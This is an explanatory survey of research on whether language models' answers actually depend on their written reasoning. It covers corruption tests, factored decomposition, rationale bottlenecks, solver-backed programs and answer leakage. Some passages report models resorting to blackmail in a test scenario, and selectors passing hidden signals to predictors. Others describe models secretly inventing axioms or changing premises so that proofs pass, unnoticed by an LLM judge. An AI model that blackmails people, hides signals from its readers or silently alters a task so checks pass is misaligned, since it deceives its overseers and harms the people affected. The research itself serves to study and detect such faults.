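If an answerer corrects the author's sum without comment and reports 21 mL, it has used the rationale, but the corruption test shows no effect. Paul and colleagues saw this problem when GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered from their own reasoning. On arithmetic, the rationale effect was 21 points for GPT-4 and 56 for ChatGPT. GPT-4 treated the altered steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones. A stronger answerer can seem to rely less on the reasoning because it is better at checking it.

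An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing something the answerer can't check. Suppose the syrup's concentration appears only in the rationale. The experimenter changes it from 20 to 25 mg per millilitre and recalculates the rest. The steps now contain no visible error, so an answerer that uses them should report 420 ÷ 25 = 16.8 mL.

Experiments on small models suggest that the quality of the training data affects how closely answers follow the reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on a simple synthetic task with varying amounts of error in the reasoning. Above a certain level of error, changing the reasoning barely changed the answer. During training, the models also became temporarily less certain when given conflicting information, which may be a sign of implicit checking. It is an open question whether large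 models learn to discount unreliable text in the same way.

### Two routes that each suffice

Suppose the answerer works out a dose of 21 mL from the question and also reads a sound rationale that ends in 21 mL. Either would have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. If the experimenter deletes the rationale, the dose stays the same, so the removal test shows no reliance. But the answerer may still have taken the dose from the rationale when it had one. Bentham and colleagues suspect something similar in capable models, whose weights may already contain the information that they write out in their reasoning.

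This can even reverse a test's results. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared human judgements of whether reasoning was faithful with a score based on how much the answer's probability changes when a single step is deleted. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain at random, the score ranked the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.23 for those with faithful reasoning and 0.41 for those with after-the-fact reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues think that a model that solved the problem can work out the missing step again. The human judgements are imperfect too, since people can't see a model's process by reading its text.

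Hiding the question shows what the answerer can do with the rationale alone, but not whether it relied on the rationale when it had both. Some researchers therefore look inside the model. *Bypassing the Rationale* describes a method that replaces the model's internal values for the reasoning text and compares the loss of performance with the loss from similar replacements elsewhere. Outsiders can't do this with a closed commercial model. They could use a method like the one Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues describe in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its internal values. It estimates how much each part of a chain contributes to the probability of later text.

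### Edits that the answerer discounts

An answerer may also ignore a replacement because it reads oddly. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect. They often seemed out of place, and the models ignored them or quickly moved on. Sentences that the same model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

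Deletion has a related weakness. Macar and colleagues found that a deleted idea often reappears later, so they repeated the deletion until the idea stopped coming back. Planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them completely had large effects.

Models can discount strange text without being able to report that someone changed it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked whether it had. The models generally did only slightly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted half the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. They detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. An irrelevant extra step was easier to find, and models that were told one had been inserted located it between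 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is also an unreliable check, because models tend to answer yes to such questions (*Sleight of Word Benchmark*, 2026).

In a two-model test, the experimenter can avoid much of this trouble by having the author write the replacements. If the author answers the nurse's question many times, most of its rationales may end in 21 mL and a few in some other dose. The rationales share a style and are equally unfamiliar to the answerer, so a consistent difference in the answerer's responses most likely comes from the rationales' content. The method requires an author that makes mistakes often enough to supply the wrong rationales.

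## Decomposed reasoning: what separating the steps guarantees

Besides altering rationales to test existing systems, researchers can try to build a system whose answer has to come from the rationale. They do this by separating the steps and controlling what the model has in its context at each one. The steps have been built around subquestions, words selected from a text, and programs that a computer runs. In the stricter designs, the separation guarantees something, but usually less than a reader of the rationale would assume.

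### How factored decomposition works

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested factored decomposition as a way of getting more trustworthy reasoning out of a language model. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
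2. The software puts each subquestion that doesn't depend on another into a fresh context, where the model answers it without the original question.
3. The model receives these subanswers and updates the list. It can copy a subquestion, drop it, or fill in a subanswer that it was waiting for.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the model writes a marker to signal that it has enough information.
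5. The model receives the original question again, along with all the subquestions and subanswers, and chooses an answer.

For the syrup, the list might begin with "How many milligrams does a 28 kg child need at 15 mg per kilogram?" and "How many millilitres contain that amount at 20 mg per millilitre?" The model can send out only the first right away, because the second depends on its answer. Once it gets the answer, 420 mg, the model rewrites the second as "How many millilitres contain 420 mg at 20 mg per millilitre?" and sends it out. The last step combines the original question with the two subanswers, 420 mg and 21 mL.

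An ordinary chain of thought, by contrast, stays in one context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested an intermediate arrangement, in which the model writes subquestions and subanswers in a single context. The text from the two kinds of decomposition can be almost identical. When the question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model in both cases wrote subquestions about when each band formed, gave 1996 and 2004, and answered yes. But in the single context it already had the question, the answer options and the year 1996 when it wrote "2004", while in the factored version it had only a question about Paramore.

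### What the 2023 experiment found

The team used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four multiple-choice sets. Two sets required combining several facts, one covered elementary science, and one contained questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. A single model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrote the subquestions in one context, answered them in others, and combined the results.

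| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy in biased contexts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning before it settles on its final answer. Factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness. It was the least accurate of the three methods, but it still beat the 79.7% that the model scored when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning.

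The middle column helps show which part of the design was responsible. Going from a chain of thought to decomposition in one context mainly changes the format, and going from there to factored decomposition adds isolation. Sensitivity to planted mistakes rose from 9.6% to 28.7% with the format change, and by another 4.9 points with isolation. Sensitivity to truncation rose by only 0.9 points with the format change, and by another 8.8 with isolation. The format change alone made the model more vulnerable to bias.

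Some of the gap on planted mistakes may also reflect fewer chances to repair a mistake in a list of subquestions. As in Lanham and colleagues' corruption test, the model rewrote the steps after the mistake and could repair it there, but in a list of subquestions the next one often just copies the wrong figure.

The bias score averages two of Turpin and colleagues' tests, which gave quite different results. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context, and 9.2 with factored decomposition. When the answer to every worked example was (A), accuracy changed by only −1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points respectively, and the researchers attribute the gain to noise. Nearly all of factored decomposition's advantage therefore comes from resistance to a user's suggestion, and it was measured in one model on four sets of questions.

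That model is more than three years old and predates models trained extensively on long reasoning, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The reasons for the differences are more likely to still apply, because they concern what each context contains.

### What isolation can and cannot stop

Suppose the nurse's message mentions that the child took 16 mL last year. A model writing one chain of thought has that figure in its context and may adjust its arithmetic to match. In factored decomposition, the model answers the subquestion "How many milligrams does a 28 kg child need at 15 mg per kilogram?" in a context that doesn't contain last year's dose, so that dose can't influence the subanswer.

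This protection doesn't extend to the last step, where the model has the nurse's message again and can disregard the subanswers and report 16 mL. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to do less harm than bias in the reasoning itself. A good reason to agree is that if the model reports 16 mL after subanswers of 420 mg and 21 mL, anyone who reads the record can see that the answer doesn't follow. A single biased chain would more likely contain a wrong calculation that makes 16 mL appear to follow.

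The first step isn't isolated either, because the model chooses the subquestions with the full message in its context. It could ask "What dose did this child take last year?" or include the figure in the wording of a subquestion. The 9.2-point fall might have come from biased subquestions, from the final step, or from both. An experimenter could find out which by removing the user's suggestion from the context of only one of the two steps.

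Isolation also removes information that the model needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that made no sense on their own, and sometimes ask them again without fixing them. In another test, users stated an opinion about themselves or the world before asking a related question. A model that ignored the opinion would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with a chain of thought. The researchers don't count this difference as a gain in faithfulness, because they suspect the subquestions left out too much about the user for the model to infer the user's views. In the same way, a subquestion about milligrams per kilogram would leave out the nurse's remark that the child has kidney disease.

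Other designs restrict the combining step as well. *FaiRR* (2022) splits logical deduction into choosing a rule, choosing facts and combining them, and strictly limits the information available at each step. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) has one model select statements from the supplied text and another draw an inference from them, which guarantees that the answer follows from the text "under certain assumptions". It also warns that a language model may answer from information in its weights instead of its context. For example, a model that remembers when Paramore formed can give the date without a rationale. Separating contexts can't prevent this, because the information in a model's weights is available at every step.

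In *PINTO* (2022), one model writes rationales and another learns to answer from them. An additional training objective is meant to make the second model's answers depend on the rationale. *PINTO* reports that this improved accuracy and faithfulness in its tests. Like the training in Paul and colleagues' FRODO, it makes the answering model more likely to rely on the rationale but doesn't guarantee that it will.

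### Bottlenecks and the argument from construction

The strictest bottlenecks are the selector-and-predictor systems described earlier, in which the predictor uses only the selected words. These systems predate chatbots and work on tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trains the two parts together, without anyone marking the important words. Training favours short selections that lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text would.

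*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) simplified the training by separating it into stages. One model learns the task from full texts. The researchers then score how important each word was to that model and keep the highest-scoring words. A new model learns the task from only those words. On five sets of texts, the best versions of this system, called FRESH, kept between 10% and 30% of each text and often lost little accuracy. On film reviews, FRESH scored 0.94 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full review. On single sentences from reviews, which have fewer words to drop, it scored 0.81 compared with 0.90.

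The case for calling such systems faithful by construction is short:

1. The predictor receives only the selected words.
2. Its verdict depends only on its weights and on what it receives.
3. Therefore, no word outside the selection influenced the predictor directly.

The predictor is guaranteed to rely entirely on the rationale, because it has no other source of information about the text. This holds however complicated the predictor is, and we can establish it without deleting or corrupting anything.

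The guarantee has two important limits, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't explain why the system selected those words or how the predictor got from them to its verdict.

### A selector that signals the answer

A reader who sees the selected words assumes that the predictor used their meaning. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case in which this assumption fails. The selector reads the whole text and works out the verdict for itself. If the verdict is negative, it passes on only the first word. If the verdict is positive, it passes on only the last word. Here are two invented restaurant reviews:

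| Review | Selector's own verdict | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner was cold and the waiter forgot us | Negative | Dinner _ _ _ _ _ _ _ |
| Lunch was superb and the waiter remembered our names | Positive | _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ names |

The blanks preserve the position of the selected word, as they do in many of these systems. The predictor only has to learn that a word at the beginning means "negative" and a word at the end means "positive". If the selector judges every review correctly, the predictor will be right every time. The selection is as short as possible and sufficient for the verdict. The argument from construction still holds, since the predictor used only "Dinner", but that word doesn't explain why the review counts as negative.

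Changing the text would show that the predictor relies completely on the rationale but does not use its meaning. Replacing "Dinner" with "Parking" would leave the verdict the same, and moving "Dinner" to the end would change it to positive.

Removing the blanks would stop this code but not others. The selector could pass on a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, or choose words that look relevant but serve as arbitrary signals to the predictor. Such codes can develop without any intention to deceive, because joint training rewards the two networks for correct verdicts whether they use a private code or an honest selection.

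Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this in real systems by training an extra network to predict the verdict from the words left out. They used passages about a beer's appearance. A model given the full passage got 87.1% of verdicts right.

| How the system chose words | Right verdicts from the selected words (%) | Right verdicts from the words left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
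| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Selector that first predicts the verdict | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with an opponent in training | 85.3 | 73.6 |

In the third row, where the selector began by predicting the verdict, the selected words led to almost as many correct verdicts as the whole passage did. Yet the selector left behind more useful evidence than a random choice of words did. This combination is hard to explain unless the selected words carried a signal beyond their ordinary meaning.

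Besides the positions of selected words, Jacovi and Goldberg tested simpler cues. They measured the length of the selected text, counted its punctuation marks and capital letters, and had a small network guess the system's verdict from these numbers. On news articles sorted into four topics, the network guessed right 46.8% of the time using text selected by Lei and colleagues' method, compared with 41.4% using the same counts from the full article. The gap is small, and as with the positions, the predictor may not have used these cues.

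A selector can also control the verdict with ordinary, meaningful words, like "disappointed" in the film review that mentions Iran. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another invented case, a long and mixed review of a book holder. One selector passes on only the word "nice", which leads the predictor to output "positive", while another passes on a fair summary of the good and bad points. A customer who thinks the verdict gave too much weight to sturdiness can check the summary, but can't tell from "nice" how the selector weighed anything, because the selector had already made the decision before passing the word on.

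The same danger exists when a language model writes the rationale. Because it writes free text, it has far more ways to signal the answer than a selector does, and the simplest is to state the answer.

### Remedies and what they give up

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to require that the words left out should be of little use. Let X be the full text, R the selected words, Rᶜ the words left out and Y the verdict. They ask for both of these:

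sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

H measures how uncertain the verdict remains for someone who has only the words left out, and h is a margin that the designer sets. The restaurant trick satisfies the first condition but fails the second, because it leaves out "cold" and "forgot us". During training, an opponent tries to predict the verdict from the words left out, and the selector earns a reward when the opponent fails.

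In the last row of the beer results, the leftovers supported 73.6% of right verdicts instead of 85.8%, while accuracy fell slightly. That is still far above the extra network's 51.3% when nothing was left out. People who saw only the leftovers guessed the verdict correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' method. A long review may contain more evidence than a short selection can hold, and a selector that passes on all the evidence could still add a comma as a signal.

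Training the two parts separately, as in FRESH, prevents them from developing a code together. Jacovi and Goldberg's position test suggests that this helps. On film reviews, the test scored 69% for Lei and colleagues' method, as reported earlier, but only 54% for FRESH. Jacovi and Goldberg could compare the two systems on five sets of texts, and FRESH's selections revealed less about the verdict on four of them. The test still did better than chance on FRESH's selections in all five sets, perhaps because FRESH's word scores come from a model that has already learned to reach verdicts on the full text. The new predictor can pick up any pattern that this leaves in the selection.

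*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) removes the separate selector. Its network reaches a verdict from each sentence of a document separately, then adopts the one with the highest confidence. To check the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages, for example, it can use the sentence "Crawford married four times". When checking claims against Wikipedia, it was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a standard model given the full text. On film reviews it scored 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for the standard model, because a review often contains both praise and criticism, so no single sentence can determine the verdict. Training with human-marked evidence raised the score to 85.8%. The method guarantees only which sentence the verdict came from, and the network may have used just a few of the words in it.

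Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first reaches a verdict from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same verdict, and the system verifies that they do. Because the verdict comes first, the selector can't influence it. In one of their examples, a model wrongly filed a business story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology. Their method showed that the model would have filed it correctly without the headline, and that any one of the words "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" was enough to cause the error. This helps someone correcting the model, but the method gives up the bottleneck, because the predictor uses the full text to reach its verdict. The selected words support the verdict but may not include everything that led to it.

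Human labels are another option. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, point out that selectors trained without them often pick shortcuts. In a film review, for example, a selector may choose "received a lukewarm response", a phrase that tends to accompany negative verdicts but reports other people's opinions. Their system compares its selections with a limited number of human-marked ones, since human marking is expensive. It uses the comparison to identify likely shortcuts and trains the predictor to treat them as uninformative.

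If the predictor did rely on "received a lukewarm response", however, then the bottleneck is working as intended when it shows those words, because the user can see a flaw in how the system predicts. Training a selector to choose the words a person would choose makes its explanations more convincing, but they become more informative only if the predictor also changes which words it relies on.

### Programs as rationales

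Much of the trouble with selectors comes from the predictor, a network that can learn any code. A fixed program can't. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the answering model with a solver, which is ordinary software that follows exact rules. A language model translates the question into a program with comments in plain English, and the solver runs it. For the syrup, the program might be:

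```
weight = 28           # child's weight in kg
dose = weight * 15    # mg of the drug
volume = dose / 20    # mL of syrup
```

The solver returns 21. The language model no longer does the arithmetic, so a dropped carry is impossible. The answering step only runs the program, so we know both what the solver used and how it used it, whereas with a selector and predictor we can't know both.

Unlike most selectors, this design also tended to improve accuracy. It beat an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten question sets. The relative gain was 6.3% on arithmetic word problems and 21.4% on working out family relationships from short stories.

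The guarantee covers only the code that runs. The solver skips the comments, and in the main experiments nothing forced them to match the code. If the line `dose = weight * 5` had the comment "multiply by 15 mg per kilogram", a nurse who read only the comment would approve a program that gives a third of the stated dose.

The guarantee also covers only what happens after the translation. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim the translation is interpretable. Suppose the language model has the old record in its context and sets the weight to 21 instead of 28. The solver will return 15.75 mL, and the program will accurately show where that figure came from. A careful reader can spot the wrong weight, which is an advantage over a fluent but muddled paragraph, but the program doesn't show why the model wrote 21.

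On questions of fact, the translation may contain nearly all the reasoning. One example in the paper asks whether a pear would sink in water. The language model supplies the densities of a pear and water, and the solver compares the two numbers. If the model had already reached the answer that pears sink, it could give the pear a higher density than water, and the solver would faithfully conclude that pears sink. The language model would then be in the same position as the selector that passes on "disappointed".

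*Logic-LM* (2023), which translates puzzles into formal logic, describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". A correct formulation is hard to produce, partly because it must include facts that people take for granted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge. Harry read Walden." People conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but a solver returns "uncertain" if the translation omits the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

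Recent work has therefore concentrated on checking the translation. *HyperLogic* (2026) presents a set of Chinese logic problems whose reference answers come from running programs. It combines independent translations by two models with several rounds of auditing and review by human experts, but warns that the models may still share a blind spot and have misread a problem in the same way. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of an ordinary chain of thought into logic and has a solver check whether the step follows from the context and the earlier steps. This can catch the dropped carry, but it doesn't establish that the model's answer came from those steps.

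The newest evidence on separating the steps comes from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026). It tested whether models cheat when they translate English premises into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then prove or refute a conclusion. A model could cheat by changing the premises without saying so, to make a proof succeed. Models that did both steps in a single pass rarely did this, even under conditions meant to encourage it.

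Splitting the job into a translation stage and a proof stage only changed the form of the problem. GPT-5 invented axioms while writing the proof, and comparing the two stages reveals them because they are missing from the translation. DeepSeek's R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language model acting as judge failed to detect the errors. In both cases the proof checker could accept the result, because a proof can be valid even if it rests on premises that nobody supplied.

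The result is consistent with those for subquestions and selected words. Separating the stages gives an investigator a record to compare and makes some faults easier to find. But a fault in the first stage still passes through the later stages intact, however rigorous they are. Faults can also enter at the end. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a certificate of correctness covers the solver's verdict but not the sentence a model then writes for the user.

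## Using the reasoning or copying the answer in it

Most rationales end by stating an answer. A sound rationale for the syrup ends with "21 mL", so an answerer can report the right dose without following any of the steps. Researchers call this answer leakage. They can't detect it by giving the answerer complete rationales and counting correct answers, so several teams have cut rationales short to see when the answerer first answers correctly.

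### Three ways for a handover to succeed

Suppose the answerer receives the nurse's question with a sound rationale and reports 21 mL. It may have copied the figure from the rationale's last line. It may have continued from partial work, taking 420 mg from the middle of the rationale and doing the division itself. Or it may have calculated the dose from the question alone.

Each of these predicts a different result when an experimenter cuts the rationale short. An answerer that copies should fail until the text includes "21 mL". One that continues from partial work should start to succeed earlier, perhaps once it has "420 mg", if it has room to do the remaining steps. One that uses its own knowledge should succeed without any rationale. The same model may do all three on different questions.

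### Rationales cut to ten lengths

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, ran this test with three open models writing the reasoning and four weaker ones answering from it, which gives 12 pairs. The table shows how often each model answered correctly using its own reasoning.

| Model | Role | AIME (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Author | 84.44 | 81.22 | 96.04 |
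| Qwen3-4B | Author | 70.00 | 75.61 | 90.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Author | 76.67 | 83.17 | 79.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answerer | 45.56 | 63.17 | 61.88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Answerer | 15.56 | 40.73 | 8.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Answerer | 36.67 | 61.95 | 24.58 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Answerer | 40.00 | 63.41 | 10.21 |

The researchers split each author's reasoning into ten segments of roughly equal length. They gave the answerer the question with no reasoning, then with the first segment, then with the first two, and so on up to the complete text. Each of these partial texts is called a prefix.

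The answerer worked in one of two modes. In the forced mode, the software ended the reasoning after the prefix and added a cue for the final answer, so the answerer had to answer immediately. In the free mode, the answerer could continue the reasoning before answering. The answerer made five attempts in each condition, and its most common answer counted as the result.

The three sets of questions have different kinds of answer, which affects how an answer can leak:

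- AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Such a number is hard to guess and easy to find in a text.
- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, which mostly test subject knowledge. An answerer may already know the answer, and a blind guess is right about one time in ten.
- ZebraLogic has puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house and which phone they own. The answer is a whole table, and it counts as correct only if every entry is right. Parts of it can appear in the reasoning long before the rest.

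With the complete reasoning, the answerers almost matched the models that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some of the gap seems to come from badly formatted answers. These results alone do not show that Qwen3-0.6B, which solves fewer than one in six AIME problems on its own, can follow competition mathematics written out by another model, because it could have copied the answer from the reasoning.

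### Answering at once

Cheng and colleagues found the first segment in which each author stated the correct answer. For AIME, a program searched for the number. For the other two sets, a language model looked for a complete statement of the answer, and its results matched the researchers' judgments in all 100 cases they checked by hand. For cases where the author was right and the answerer was right with at least one prefix, they compared the point where the answerer first succeeded with the point where the answer first appeared.

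| First right answer came before the full answer appeared | AIME (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer at once | 5.5 | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| Free to continue reasoning | 88.11 | Not given | 77.1 |

On AIME, 94.5% of first successes in the forced mode came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the reasoning. When all four answerers received Qwen3-4B's reasoning, their accuracy rose almost together, although their unaided scores ranged from 15.56% to 45.56%. Copying explains this well, because a weak model can copy a number as easily as a strong one.

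The program counted any standalone match of the answer's number as a leak. If the answer is 25 and the author first writes 25 for some other quantity, the program records the leak too early. Some of the 94.5% may be coincidental matches. In the free mode, the same error makes the share of successes before the leak look too small.

The 64.4% figure is good evidence against copying, but weak evidence that the answerers used the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, their scores already differed with no reasoning, and the models stayed in roughly the same order through much of the text, which suggests they often answered from their own knowledge. Lucky guesses may also raise the figure, because an answerer has several chances to pick the right option before the answer appears, and its first success counts even if it changes its answer at the next prefix.

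In ZebraLogic, an answerer can copy most of its answer even if the author never stated the answer in full, so we need to count the individual entries that appear in the text. By the time forced answerers first got a puzzle right, an average of 82.8% of the table's entries had appeared. An answerer that has most of the entries can often fill in the rest by elimination, since the one person left must live in the one house left.

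### Continuing from partial work

When the answerers could continue the reasoning, 88.11% of their first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared in the text. The forced mode used the same text and differed only in not letting them continue. On one problem, the author first stated the answer 70% of the way through. Before that point, every forced answerer was wrong, while several that could continue had already solved the problem.

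On ZebraLogic, free answerers first succeeded after receiving an average of 37.7% of the entries, less than half the share that forced answerers needed. The free answerers evidently worked out many of the remaining entries themselves.

The 88.11% needs some caution, because it seems to include problems that the answerer could solve with no help. Cheng and colleagues' next analysis is better evidence. They kept only the AIME cases in which the answerer failed without a prefix and then succeeded before the answer appeared. This left 494 prefixes, which a language model sorted by the kind of help they gave:

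- 235 (47.57%) mainly offered an approach, such as a way to set up or divide the problem.
- 234 (47.37%) contained a derivation, meaning concrete progress such as an equation or a partial calculation.
- 25 (5.06%) were mixed or unclear.

In one problem, players take turns removing one or four tokens. GPT-OSS-20B's prefix included the rule that a position is lost if both possible moves leave the opponent in a winning position. The answerer still had to work out which positions are lost and count them, so the prefix helped with the approach.

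Another problem asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b and c add up to 300 and meet a second condition. Here the prefix had already reduced that condition to an equation:

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

This is a derivation, but much work remains. Together with the sum of 300, the equation implies that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100. The answerer then has to count each triple exactly once, which gives 601.

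The labels are rough. The researchers agreed with the language model's labels in 42 of the 50 cases they checked, and setting up an equation could reasonably count as either kind of help. Given this disagreement, the near-even split shows only that both kinds are common.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that partial reasoning can help a weaker model. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that a model reaches the right answer if it continues from there, and estimate it by running the model many times. With as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning, weaker models could solve some competition problems they had failed alone. Even Qwen3-0.6B improved with partial reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different company.

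They also found chains whose potential stayed near zero until the end and then rose sharply. On inspection, these were nearly always lucky guesses, in which the model stated a correct answer that its earlier steps did not support. On 2024 AIME problems, this pattern appeared in 20% of the correct chains from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none from the much larger Qwen3-32B. If one model passes a chain like this to another, only its stated answer is useful.

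### Is it enough to delete the answer?

One way to try to rule out copying is to delete the stated answer from the rationale. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, had a separate model do this, and the answerers still converged on shared answers, including wrong ones. But the last steps remain after deletion, and they may already determine the answer. If someone removes "21 mL" from the syrup rationale but leaves "420 ÷ 20", the answerer only has to do the division.

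An early step can also settle most of a problem. Bachmann and colleagues give an example from the 1989 AIME, which asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. It becomes easy with this identity:

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Substituting n = 28 gives 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. A rationale that ended at the identity would not contain 869, even though its author would have done all the difficult work.

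The objection is correct, but these cases still aren't copying. An answerer that completes 420 ÷ 20 has used the content of the rationale, and would give a different dose if the rationale had 320 instead of 420. How much of the reasoning the answerer did itself remains uncertain, so anyone who reports that an answerer "continued the reasoning" should also report how much work the rationale left for it to do.

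Comparing the two modes gives a rough measure of this. If an answerer fails when forced to answer at once but succeeds from the same prefix when free to continue, the prefix did not contain an answer it could simply copy. This was the usual pattern on AIME before the answer appeared in the text. The remaining work may still have been easy, since a small model may need to write out even a short calculation.

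Cutting a rationale off before the answer is also safer than deleting the answer from it, because cutting also removes later checks and restatements. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models prefixes of reasoning written by 12 open models. They measured how legible each open model's reasoning is to a weaker model by averaging the small models' accuracy over all prefix lengths. They then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for any prefix in which a detector had found the correct answer.

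The ranking of the models that wrote the reasoning stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means no change. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception. Its score on mathematics problems fell from 0.600 to 0.431, dropping it from first place to sixth, and on graduate-level science questions it dropped from second to ninth. Much of its apparent advantage seems to have come from stating its answers earlier. OpenReasoning-32B's score on the mathematics problems hardly changed, going from 0.577 to 0.580.

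On mathematics, the detector missed about a quarter of the answer statements that people had marked, so some of the supposedly answer-free prefixes probably contained an answer.

In another check, Roytburg and colleagues gave the small models reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The author models whose correct reasoning helped most also tended to do the least harm when they were wrong. If they had scored well only because their answers were easy to copy, their wrong reasoning should have done the most harm. Wrong reasoning still lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

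The answer usually appears late in the reasoning. In Roytburg and colleagues' three sets of questions, the median first appearance was 87% to 89% of the way through correct reasoning, although 10% to 16% of the texts stated the answer before the halfway point. The timing also depends on whether the author already had the answer when it wrote the rationale. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model with the answer already in its context tends to state it early and write reasoning that leads to it. An author that took last year's dose from an old record might do the same, and even a short prefix of its rationale could then reveal the dose.

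### Problems beyond the answerer's ability

Li and Goyal's results with partial reasoning were less encouraging. Besides inserting distracting text, they gave ten models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. They tested each model on mathematics problems it had solved in at most one of eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten models, no model averaged more than 9.2%.

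When each model instead worked on its own set of hard problems, the averages ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. But about 18.6% of the prefixes contained the correct answer, and the answerers often rejected it and went on to a wrong one. With 80% of the reasoning, for example, R1-Qwen-1.5B had the correct answer in its context 46.2% of the time but solved only 43.0% of the problems. So a model that is free to keep reasoning won't necessarily copy a leaked answer.

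The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference between Li and Goyal's results and those of Cheng and colleagues, who excluded a problem only if the answerer's most common answer without help was right. A model that sometimes solved a problem alone could therefore still count as having failed it. Cheng and colleagues' answerers also had a new chance to succeed at each prefix length, whereas Li and Goyal averaged over the lengths. Partial reasoning seems to help most with problems just beyond what the answerer can do reliably.

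On problems that the models always solved alone, Li and Goyal's answerers were right at least 98% of the time when given another model's partial reasoning. The answerers may not have used that reasoning to reach their answers.

Li and Goyal also forced models to answer coding problems immediately. They conclude that models can't genuinely continue from the supplied reasoning, and that continuing sometimes makes them discard correct information. Their figures support this for some models, such as DeepMath-1.5B, which solved 36.2% of problems when it continued and 35.9% when it answered immediately. But OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 49.4% when it continued and 35.1% when it answered immediately, so the extra reasoning evidently helped it.

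The match between the two models may also matter. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), one model continued another's unfinished solution, and pairs from the same model family worked together better than pairs from different families. On mathematics problems, the pairs gradually did better as the first model's part of the solution got longer, but they still did worse than a model working without a handover.

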